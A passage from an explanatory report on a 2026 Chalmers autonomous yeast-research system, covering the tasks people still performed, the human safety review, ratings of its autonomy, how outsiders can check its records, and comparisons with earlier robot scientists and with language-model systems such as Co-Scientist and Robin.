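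Updating the rules would be harder. The rule search uses facts about deletion strains, whereas the experiments changed the medium around a single strain. A fact such as "added lysine raises resistance to sucrose" doesn't fit the search's input format. The graph database can represent it with organism states, but someone would have to translate those records back into Datalog and allow the search to use them.

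The system would also have to decide how much to trust each new fact. If it accepted every interaction with a p-value below 0.05, false positives would enter the database and influence later hypotheses. Storing the uncertainty with each result would reduce this risk, and so would repeating an experiment before changing the rules. Brunnsåker writes that truly closed-loop discovery will require systems to learn much more from failure and reason under uncertainty, while remaining interpretable. With estimates of uncertainty, the system could also choose experiments by their expected information per unit cost.

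Other work in Gower's thesis suggests how software might judge a proposed addition to its knowledge. Researchers trained a neural network on 70% of the facts in a yeast knowledge graph, representing the graph as boxes in a mathematical space. They then measured how far the boxes moved when they added the remaining facts and when they added random statements. For most types of relation, the shifts differed significantly between the two. Gower considers the results promising but says that the technique needs refinement and that it is still unclear what the size of a shift means.

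*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* describes feedback in which AI continuously reviews hypotheses against results as they accumulate and records which hypothesis led to each result. Scientists still choose which experiments to pursue. The Chalmers database already keeps such a record, but the system doesn't continuously review its hypotheses. After the aminoadipate experiment, for example, nothing prompted the system to reconsider its other hypotheses about formic acid until hypothesis 9 came up.

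Gower argues that a robot scientist should work by active learning, with each cycle improving its predictions. Researchers could test for improvement by comparing an updated system with a copy that keeps its original rules and weights. Both would predict the results of new experiments, and the updated system should be right more often. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 70% correct would take about 93 hypotheses from each version, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If Eve ran one plate per hypothesis, one after another, at 20 hours per plate, the growth alone would take about five months.

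## Checking what people still had to do

According to Brunnsåker and colleagues, the only human work during the study was preparing solutions and reference samples, moving some plates and files between machines, and reviewing each plan for safety. This list covers only running the experiments. The researchers also made many choices beforehand and interpreted the results afterwards.

### Human tasks at each stage

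| Stage | What people did | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rule mining | Chose the databases, the kinds of record to keep and the permitted forms of rule | Directed the research |
| Choice of hypotheses | Limited the tests to pairs of a stressor and an added nutrient | Directed the research |
| Planning | Wrote the prompts, including the scientific background and the laboratory's limits | Directed the research |
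| Safety review | Checked each chosen plan | Could block an experiment |
| Preparation | Made the stock solutions and reference samples | Supplied the machines |
| Growth and measurement | Carried some plates, and moved scripts and data between machines that were not networked | Linked the machines |
| Analysis | Chose the statistical models and the limits for excluding data | Directed the research |
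| Interpretation | Compared the results with the literature and wrote the article | Gave the results their meaning |

The choice of databases and rule forms affects what the experiment tests, while carrying a plate only takes time. In the caffeine experiment, people had already decided that the hypothesis would concern resistance to a chemical, that the robot would add a nutrient and that the yeast would grow for 20 hours. Within those limits, software picked arginine and caffeine, and the language model picked the doses.

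Choosing which compounds to stock takes more judgment than the routine work of making the solutions. With a different stock list, the follow-up experiment might not have been about aminoadipate.

People also seem to do some of the scheduling, since Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that more comprehensive software for coordinating the machines would make the system "truly autonomous". They think custom robots or a better laboratory layout could eliminate the plate transfers. The article lists three of its seven authors, Brunnsåker, Prajakta Naval and Erik Bjurström, under "investigation", the standard term for performing experiments and collecting data.

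The main text doesn't report how many hours people worked or how often they had to rescue a failed run. Fox and Martens (2026), in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, note that experienced technicians routinely deal with clogs, precipitates and contamination that can stop an autonomous system. They recommend that automated facilities track failed runs and the average time to recover from them. Similar figures from Chalmers would show how much human help each plate needed.

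### The safety review

A person reviews the plan after the second agent selects it and before the third converts it into a file. The laboratory's safety regulations require this review. The reviewer could, for example, stop an experiment that uses too much of a toxic compound or combines chemicals that react dangerously. The main text doesn't give the number of plans the reviewer changed or rejected.

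The robot could use only compounds the laboratory had in stock, so the range of possible dangers was fairly narrow. Some of the more obvious hazards were in the fixed protocol, which uses cold methanol and boiling ethanol, both flammable. The language model did not choose these steps, so the researchers had to make them safe when they designed the protocol.

The third agent could still write a wrong dose into the file after the person has approved the plan, and the automatic checks could miss the error if the dose was within the laboratory's limits. If the person approved the final file instead of the plan, they could catch such an error.

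People also helped decide which hypotheses to test in the laboratory. In the inositol and salt study described in Brunnsåker's thesis, the researchers passed over some highly ranked candidates for safety reasons, for example because a compound could cause cancer. Such decisions are sensible, but they can influence what a system discovers.

Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that additional agents could eventually do the review by querying chemical safety databases and checking plans against internal regulations, though they acknowledge that automated safety review is still under development. This seems feasible for simple plans like theirs, because software can look up the few well-known compounds they name. But the danger also depends on the amount and the setting. Concentrated formic acid burns skin, while a 200-microlitre culture at 10 mM contains only about 0.09 milligrams of it. A program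 that looked up only the compound's name could not distinguish between these cases.

### The case for keeping people in charge

For that last point they cite *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which goes further and argues that developers should put risk control ahead of autonomy. One reason is that a plan can look correct and still be dangerous. A chemical synthesis might follow the right procedure but give off a toxic gas, which an expert could foresee from experience and a language model might miss. Actions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in sequence, so checking them one at a time is not enough.

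Tang and colleagues therefore recommend closer expert supervision while automatic safeguards are immature. They would allow autonomous work only in low-risk settings that people have tested thoroughly, and suggest that a committee of experts could approve each use of a critical tool. They concede that more thorough checks slow a system down. At Chalmers the delay would be small, since even a one-hour review would add only 5% to the 20 hours of growth.

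Their article makes a general argument about risks. They did not test attacks on existing systems, and they say their analysis doesn't apply to well-designed systems with comprehensive safeguards and specialist knowledge. The yeast study used familiar compounds and a fixed protocol, so it is close to the low-risk work for which they would allow autonomy.

They also propose expanding a system's autonomy gradually as it meets safety targets. Chalmers could do this by letting software approve plans whose compounds, combinations and doses a person has already approved, and sending all other plans to a reviewer. Eight experiments are too few to show that such a filter is safe. To show with 95% confidence that it wrongly approves fewer than 1% of dangerous plans, the researchers would need to test it on about 300 dangerous plans without a failure. They could write these plans for the test and would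 not need to run them.

Fox and Martens take a similar position in their 2026 guidance. They would build limits on goals, reagents and procedures into autonomous systems and require human approval before high-risk actions. They also want institutions to extend the work of existing biosafety committees to automated laboratories. Chalmers went further in one respect by having a person review every plan, including those with little apparent risk.

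Training is another reason, besides safety, to keep people involved. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* recommends that laboratories consider which tasks they should automate, as well as which they can. It gives the example of schools that still teach children to write by hand, although typing is faster, because handwriting helps them learn. Brunnsåker is similarly concerned that early-career scientists may get less practice in critical thinking if machines take over generating hypotheses and analyzing data.

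### How the researchers describe the human role

Wik's announcement says the system makes discoveries with "minimal human intervention", and Euronews used almost the same phrase. The journal article describes the workflow as "not fully automated". In one chapter of his thesis, Brunnsåker writes that the remaining human steps are "easily automated if need be", which is more optimistic than the article's comments on the safety review. But in the conclusion he calls the autonomy of such systems limited.

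He also warns that automation is risky when nobody oversees the decisions of opaque models, and says this applies to parts of the Chalmers workflow. He doesn't specify which parts, but the conversion of plans into files is a likely example. His warning doesn't contradict the announcement, because a system can run with little human help and still need more human oversight. When people intervene less often, they also have fewer chances to notice a mistake.

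King and Tiukova say in the announcement that, for now, autonomous AI will augment scientists rather than replace them, by taking over more of the routine cycles of forming and testing hypotheses. King adds that people are still essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing ethics. This matches how the study worked.

In the thesis, Brunnsåker expects machines to manage data and experiments while people concentrate on creativity, interpretation and intuition. King and Tiukova include forming hypotheses in the routine cycle, though many scientists would count it as creative work. "Routine" is a fair description for this system because all its hypotheses followed one general form. People did the more creative work of devising that form and a way to test it.

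### Rating the system's autonomy

Beal and Rogers (2020), in *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering*, adapted a scale for self-driving cars to biology laboratories:

- **Level 0:** People do essentially all the work.
- **Level 1:** Machines help with particular tasks, but people set up each one.
- **Level 2:** Machines also fill in the details of a plan or check their own operation for common problems.
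- **Level 3:** The system runs several full cycles, and people step in only for anomalies and at the end of a batch.
- **Level 4:** The system carries out all the protocols and routine analysis, while people interpret the results against the goals and adjust the plans.
- **Level 5:** People only set goals and receive results.

Levels 3 to 5 describe a whole system, so an individual stage can reach Level 2 at most. The table applies the definitions to the Chalmers system. It includes curation (preparing information for the machines) and configuration (connecting one stage to the next), which Beal and Rogers say people often overlook.

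| Stage | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Curation | 1 | Software converts and searches the data, but people select the sources and write the conversion files |
| Design | 2 | Software turns a rule into a detailed plan and checks the resulting file |
| Preparing the plate | 1 | A robot dispenses the liquids, but people make the stock solutions, and the main text describes no automatic check of the volumes |
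| Growth and measurement | 2 | Software runs the instruments and uses blanks, reference samples and a sensor to detect faults |
| Analysis | 2 | Software removes outliers, fits the models and ranks metabolites for a follow-up |
| Configuration | 1 | Programs translate plans into instructions, but people carry some plates, scripts and data |

Level 3 requires every stage to reach at least Level 2 and the system to run several cycles without human intervention. The Chalmers system meets neither condition, so on a strict reading it is a Level 2 system with some Level 1 stages. Most automation in bioprocess development, a related field, is also at Levels 1 to 2, according to a review described in The Medicine Maker's *AI and the future of bioprocess labs*.

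Beal and Rogers write that Adam and Eve "arguably" reached Level 4, because they could set up experiments from hypotheses and adjust the hypotheses using the results. The Chalmers system did both, although it used results to form a new hypothesis only once. By this more generous reading, it would also be at Level 4, even though people carried plates and reviewed the plans.

*Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) describes another scale, which rates hardware and software separately. The Chalmers hardware counts as an automated workflow rather than a fully automated laboratory, the top category, in which people only restock, reset and maintain the equipment. The software rating depends on whether one follow-up, the aminoadipate experiment, is enough to count as "multiple" cycles. If it is, the overall rating is Level 4. Otherwise, the system ran single cycles within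 limits set by people, and the overall rating is Level 3.

Tobias and Wahab consider software autonomy more important for scientific progress than hardware autonomy, because robots rarely do anything a person in a laboratory could not. On that view, automating the plate transfers at Chalmers would matter less than having the system learn from its failed predictions.

### What an outsider can check

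The graph database holds the prompts, responses, plans and results. The researchers also published their code and data on the research repository Zenodo, and the raw mass spectrometry files on MassIVE, a repository for such data.

An outsider could use these records to check much of the caffeine experiment. They could recalculate the mined link with arginine, compare the plan with the file and refit the growth model. The database includes failed predictions, so they can also check the system's success rate.

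Automation makes some records more precise. Brunnsåker complains in the thesis that protocols often contain vague instructions such as "shake vigorously". The article gives a speed of 1,600 revolutions per minute and a time of two minutes for the robotic extraction. It gives the mixing time but not the speed for the reference samples, which a person prepared.

However, a complete record of the instructions does not prove that the experiment followed them. A badly made caffeine stock, for example, would not show up in the plan, the file or the dispensing scheme. The stored items listed in the article also don't include the plate transfers or the safety reviewer's decisions. A log of who did what, when and why would help fill these gaps.

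The records also can't show why GPT-4o chose one plan over another. The second agent's response may include reasons, but a language model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its answer. Tang and colleagues list such unfaithful explanations among the risks of AI scientists. Outsiders can't inspect the model's internal calculations either, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output.

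Researchers could still test how the model chooses by giving it the same drafts many times in different orders. If it usually picked whichever draft came first, the order would matter more than the three official criteria. This test would work only while OpenAI offered the August 2024 version of the model.

Readers can also check only some of the researchers' own choices. For example, the published code shows which settings they used for the rule search, but not which others they tried and rejected, unless they kept the earlier versions.

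## Comparing the system with other automated scientists

Ross King's earlier robot scientists used laboratory results over several rounds, but the Chalmers system did so once. Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, two language-model systems published in *Nature* in 2026, address broader questions, but people do the laboratory work.

### The first robot scientist

In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, King, Whelan and colleagues (2004) gave their machine a problem with known answers. The machine had to match eight yeast genes to the enzymes they encode, all of which help make aromatic amino acids such as tryptophan.

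Each of the eight deletion strains grew only if the robot added the right nutrient. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists nine nutrients available to the robot. Two of them, anthranilate and then indole, are formed on the way to tryptophan. If a strain grew with indole but not with anthranilate, the missing enzyme had to act between the two. Three enzymes act there, and the robot could not tell them apart because the laboratory had none of the intermediate compounds. With these nutrients, the robot could match only three of the eight genes to a single enzyme.

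Using the nutrients singly or in pairs gave 45 possible experiments per strain, or 360 in all. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days. Software instead chose the experiment that minimised the expected cost of reaching the answer. After each result, it discarded the hypotheses that did not fit and chose again, for up to five rounds. This strategy performed about as well as human experimenters. It cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, which may rule out few hypotheses, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

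### Adam and the orphan enzymes

King's group commissioned Adam at the end of 2005, according to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010). Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material* calls the 2004 machine "semiautomated". Adam repeated that machine's task with automatic cycles and did slightly better.

In *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009), Adam looked for unknown answers, namely the genes behind yeast's orphan enzymes. Its software started from a logical model of about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, and generated hypotheses in three steps:

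1. Find a reaction in the model that has no known gene.
2. Find genes for the same type of enzyme in other organisms.
3. Search yeast for genes with similar sequences, and propose that they encode the missing enzyme.

To test a hypothesis, Adam grew the deletion strain and ordinary yeast, each with and without a related metabolite. Each of the four combinations had 24 cultures. The hypothesis passed if the metabolite affected the two strains differently. The Chalmers test has much the same form but uses a stressor instead of a gene deletion.

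Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and 18 had p-values below 0.05. The literature already contained strong evidence for five of the 18, and one was probably wrong, which left 12 new results. Adam treated the five known cases as open questions because its database was incomplete. These five were useful as positive controls, but they also show that a gap in a database is weak evidence that a finding is new.

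The probable mistake concerned *BCY1*, which Adam identified as the gene for an enzyme that breaks down glutamine. All 11 metabolites tested had the expected effect. But *BCY1* encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which may be enough to explain the results. Adam's model did not include regulation. Similarly, the correct growth prediction in the aminoadipate result at Chalmers did not confirm the proposed cause.

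Adam scored 18 out of 20 and the Chalmers system three out of nine, but Adam's test was easier. Adam's hypotheses needed only a detectable difference between the strains, whereas a Chalmers hypothesis also had to predict the direction of the effect. If any significant change in resistance counted, the Chalmers system would score six out of nine. Adam also had a stronger starting point in sequence similarity, because genes with similar sequences often do similar jobs.

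For one enzyme, the researchers checked Adam's conclusions by a different method. They purified the proteins encoded by three candidate genes and confirmed that all three carried out the reaction. The Chalmers study has no comparable check on its interactions.

People also contributed a lot to Adam. The University of Cambridge reports that two of its biologists helped build the logical model and designed the media and growth conditions. Adam could run unattended for a few days, but King, Rowland and colleagues called its hardware and software "brittle" and advised keeping a technician nearby. They also acknowledged that the knowledge it produced was modest.

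### Eve's search for drugs

Eve was still under development when Sparkes and colleagues described it in 2010. In *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (2015), Williams, Bilsland and colleagues used the name "Eve" for the robots together with the software that chose what to test.

The drug search also used yeast. The researchers replaced the yeast's gene for DHFR, an enzyme cells need to grow, with the malaria parasite's version in some strains and the human version in another. They then grew the strains together in each well. A promising compound slowed the strains with the parasite's enzyme but not the one with the human enzyme.

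Eve first screened 4,800 compounds. Its software then fitted a regression to predict a compound's activity from its chemical structure. Using active learning, the software picked 96 untested compounds, favouring those with high predicted activity or very uncertain predictions. Eve tested them at several doses, and the software updated the regression with the results. The researchers ran this loop three times. In simulations based on a full screen of 14,400 compounds, the cheapest strategy was to test only between a third and a half of the library.

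Eve made its best-known finding outside this loop, through an ordinary screen of some 1,600 approved drugs, because the researchers considered that library too small for active learning. The finding was that TNP-470, a compound that researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, inhibits DHFR from the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* at about a thousandth of the concentration needed for human DHFR. The paper therefore demonstrated a closed loop and a useful discovery separately.

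The human role resembled the one at Chalmers. People engineered the yeast strains, defined the problem, maintained the stocks and started some of the programs by hand. Williams and colleagues wrote that those program steps could be fully automated if necessary, and Brunnsåker wrote something similar about his own system ten years later.

### Three rounds on a model of yeast

In 2019, Coutant and colleagues used Eve to improve a computer model of the diauxic shift, yeast's switch from consuming glucose to consuming ethanol. The model combines gene regulation with metabolism to predict how well a deletion strain will grow.

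The first round used existing data to enlarge a model from the literature. In the second round, software chose 80 deletion strains whose growth would be most informative, and another 80 were picked at random. Eve grew both sets, and the researchers used each set to refine a separate copy of the model. Both copies then predicted the growth of 281 test strains better than the model had before refinement.

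In the third round, software picked the 81 strains on which the two copies disagreed most. Eve grew these too, and the copy refined with planned experiments was significantly more accurate. Choosing strains this way efficiently shows which copy is better, but it exaggerates the average difference between them. The Chalmers study did not compare planned experiments with random ones.

The better model had 92 more genes and 1,048 more interactions than the one from the literature, which were added from existing data in the first round. The software that learned from Eve's experiments could only remove interactions in this study, so the feedback corrected the model without extending it. Coutant and colleagues called the cycles semiautomated and wrote that properly improving such models would take hundreds or thousands of cycles.

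### What the 2026 system added

The Chalmers system's main technical addition is metabolomics. Coutant and colleagues considered growth curves reliable but "not highly informative", and planned to add other measurements. The Chalmers researchers' metabolite data showed that added glutamate did not clearly build up in the cells, so the spermine result was not the complete success that growth curves alone would have suggested.

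The Chalmers system also adds a language model, GPT-4o, which could write experiment plans from a text description of the laboratory. Adam's experiments followed a format that biologists had fixed in advance, and the researchers needed dedicated software to plan them. The hypotheses in the Chalmers study were simple enough that a template would also have worked.

The Chalmers system also covers a wider range of questions. Adam searched for the gene that encodes an enzyme, and Eve searched for compounds that inhibit one, whereas the Chalmers database produced hypotheses about many chemicals and 16 amino acids. This breadth makes feedback harder because the hypotheses are only loosely connected. *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024) partly attributes Adam's success to its compact theory, which left out many known facts and generated only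 hypotheses that the robot could test.

The older systems closed the loop more fully. The 2004 machine eliminated hypotheses after each experiment, Eve updated its regression model after each batch, and Coutant and colleagues showed that their model's predictions improved. At Chalmers, the results led to one new hypothesis but changed none of the existing models.

### Co-Scientist and Robin

Google DeepMind (2026) describes Co-Scientist as a group of Gemini-based agents that generate, debate and improve hypotheses. The agents compare the hypotheses in a kind of tournament. Much of the revision therefore happens in text, before anyone runs an experiment.

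Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug candidates* (2026) reports that Co-Scientist proposed KIRA6, a compound nobody had tested against acute myeloid leukaemia. In cell cultures, KIRA6 killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells. Two other projects concerned liver fibrosis and antimicrobial resistance.

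According to Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026), oncologists reviewed Co-Scientist's proposals for reusing approved drugs against leukaemia and selected some for laboratory testing. The success of those tests reflects the experts' judgement as well as the quality of the proposals.

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, relies more on experimental data. Two of its agents search the literature, and a third analyses laboratory results. The researchers asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and proposed drugs that might do this. The team then tested Robin's proposals in the laboratory (Ghareeb, 2026, *Robin*).

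Ripasudil, a glaucoma drug used in Japan, increased this clearing process 1.89-fold and did better than an earlier candidate. Robin also proposed measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and its analysis of the data found a threefold rise in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene biologists had already linked to the disease. Human analysts reached the same conclusions from the raw data.

Robin's feedback went further than the Chalmers system's in that its language models interpreted the results and proposed what to do next. At Chalmers, GPT-4o planned each experiment but did not analyse the data, and the follow-up was chosen by regression.

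The Chalmers system automated more of the laboratory work. Robin's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)*, calls the approach "semi-autonomous". Both *Nature* papers name better connections to automated laboratories as a priority, and Nature Asia (2026) reports that both teams intend to always keep a scientist in the loop. Robin's developers estimate that it cut the thinking time for one discovery cycle from about 900 hours to less than two, not counting the time people spent on the experiments.

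The same abstract calls Robin the first AI system to discover and validate new drug candidates autonomously with a laboratory in the loop. That claim depends heavily on its wording, because in 2015 Eve was already choosing compounds based on its own results and had robots to test them. Robin's advance was to start from a disease and work out what to measure, which people had decided for Eve.

Robin's developers acknowledged in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that ripasudil was not a bold, novel leap. Olivier Elemento, who wrote a *Nature* commentary on both papers, observed that the confirmed hypotheses mostly recombine facts already in the literature. The Chalmers rules have the same limitation.

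### A language model with robots

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed plates of different protein-making mixtures, each containing cell extract, DNA and nutrients. Robots at Ginkgo Bioworks made and measured the mixtures, and GPT-5 used the data from each round to design the next plates. People mainly prepared reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines.

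After six rounds, the protein cost 40% less per gram than with the best earlier method. This result is more practical than any at Chalmers, and the loop ran more times. But the task was also better suited to a loop, because each mixture's cost and yield immediately showed whether GPT-5's changes had helped. The Chalmers system was used to investigate how amino acids affect resistance, and a higher or lower AUC does not answer that question.

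*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, argues that closing the loop depends on much more than a language model. One of its examples is A-Lab, an automated laboratory that makes inorganic materials and predates the current wave of agents. In January 2026, A-Lab's researchers corrected their claims about how many of its materials were new and how well the syntheses had worked, so the review treats A-Lab as evidence that the parts can work together and does not rely on its count of discoveries. It is sensible to be equally cautious about the new interactions at Chalmers.

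### Drug pairs for breast cancer

King has also tested the opposite way of generating hypotheses. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, a 2025 study, he and his co-authors asked GPT-4 directly for pairs of approved drugs that might work together against breast cancer. The drugs had to be in use for other diseases, and each pair had to affect a line of cancer cells more than a line of non-cancerous breast cells.

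Three of the first 12 pairs had higher synergy scores than the positive controls. The researchers gave GPT-4 these results and asked for new pairs, and three of the next four had positive synergy scores. The two success rates, 25% and 75%, are not directly comparable, because beating the positive controls is a stricter standard than having a positive score. Even if the standard had been the same, chance alone would put at least three of the six successes in the last four pairs about 12% of the time. The study shows that GPT-4 could propose useful pairs, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 learned from the feedback.

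The two teams also view hallucination differently. The Chalmers researchers used logical rules partly to prevent unsupported statements. The breast cancer team argues that some hallucinations may be useful in science, because an idea that does not follow from the training text could still be true, and an experiment can test it. This is reasonable if tests are cheap, but it is riskier when the hallucination is about a fact the experiment relies on, such as the safe dose of a chemical.

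The success rates cannot show which method is better, because three out of 12 and three out of nine are statistically indistinguishable and the experiments measured different things. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review that discusses the breast cancer study, notes that researchers have done little to compare AI hypotheses with those of experts. It also raises the concern that language models may reinforce existing ideas instead of suggesting new directions.

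### Logical rules or freer hypotheses

Brunnsåker claims in his thesis that the logic-based approach has many advantages over systems such as Co-Scientist. The clearest is traceability, because anyone can follow a mined rule back to its records. A language model can cite papers for a hypothesis, but it may not have derived the hypothesis from them. Gower and colleagues also warn against relying on language models to judge theories, because researchers know little about how the models were trained and cannot interrogate them.

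Language-model systems can provide some traceability too. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a system that analyses datasets and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then links every statement in its report to code or a paper. Readers can therefore check each statement, and they need to, because independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. Traceable hypotheses can also be wrong, as most of the growth predictions at Chalmers were.

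No shared test shows that the logic-based approach leads to better discoveries, and the Chalmers researchers did not compare their planner with and without its logical scaffold. The existing results arguably favour the freer systems, whose proposals led to drug candidates with a possible medical use. However, Chalmers reported the outcome of all nine hypotheses, including the failures, while experts had already filtered some of Co-Scientist's proposals.

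The case for freer hypotheses is strong. A language model can draw on mechanisms, unusual measurements and papers that no database has recorded as logical facts. It can also propose a different kind of experiment, as Robin did when it suggested collecting gene activity data. The Chalmers rules could not have produced that suggestion, because people had fixed the form of every hypothesis in advance. Current models may also need less scaffolding than GPT-4o did.

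The two approaches could also work together. A current language model could propose hypotheses freely, and researchers could search the yeast database for records that support or contradict each one. To compare the approaches fairly, researchers could give a language model and the rule-mining program the same list of stock chemicals and have both predict which amino acids change resistance to each stressor. Eve could test both sets of predictions, along with randomly chosen pairs of amino acids and stressors, without the analysts knowing the source of each pair.

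| System | Source of hypotheses | Who or what ran the experiments | Feedback | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First robot scientist (2004) | Logic program | Robot, semiautomated | Up to five rounds | Matched known yeast genes to enzymes at low cost |
| Adam (2009) | Logical model and sequence searches | Robots, with a technician nearby | Automatic repeat of the 2004 cycles; the 20 new hypotheses came from databases | 12 new links between genes and enzymes, one enzyme checked by hand |
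| Eve (2015) | Regression on chemical structure | Robots, with some programs started by people | Three rounds of 96 compounds | TNP-470 as a malaria lead, found by ordinary screening |
| Coutant and colleagues (2019) | Model of yeast regulation and metabolism | Eve | Three semiautomated rounds, two with new experiments | A more accurate model; planned experiments beat random ones |
| Breast cancer study (2025) | GPT-4 | Researchers, using cell lines | One, from the first results to new pairs | Three of 12 pairs beat the controls, then three of four had positive scores |
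| Co-Scientist (2026) | Gemini agents | Researchers | Many rounds of debate in text | KIRA6 as a leukaemia candidate |
| Robin (2026) | Language-model agents | Researchers | Results led to new drug candidates and a gene activity experiment | Ripasudil as a candidate for macular degeneration |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo (2026) | GPT-5 | Robots, with people handling reagents | Six rounds | Protein at 40% lower cost |
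| Chalmers system (2026) | Mined rules and regression; GPT-4o planned the tests | Robots, with people moving some plates | One follow-up | Three of nine growth predictions correct |
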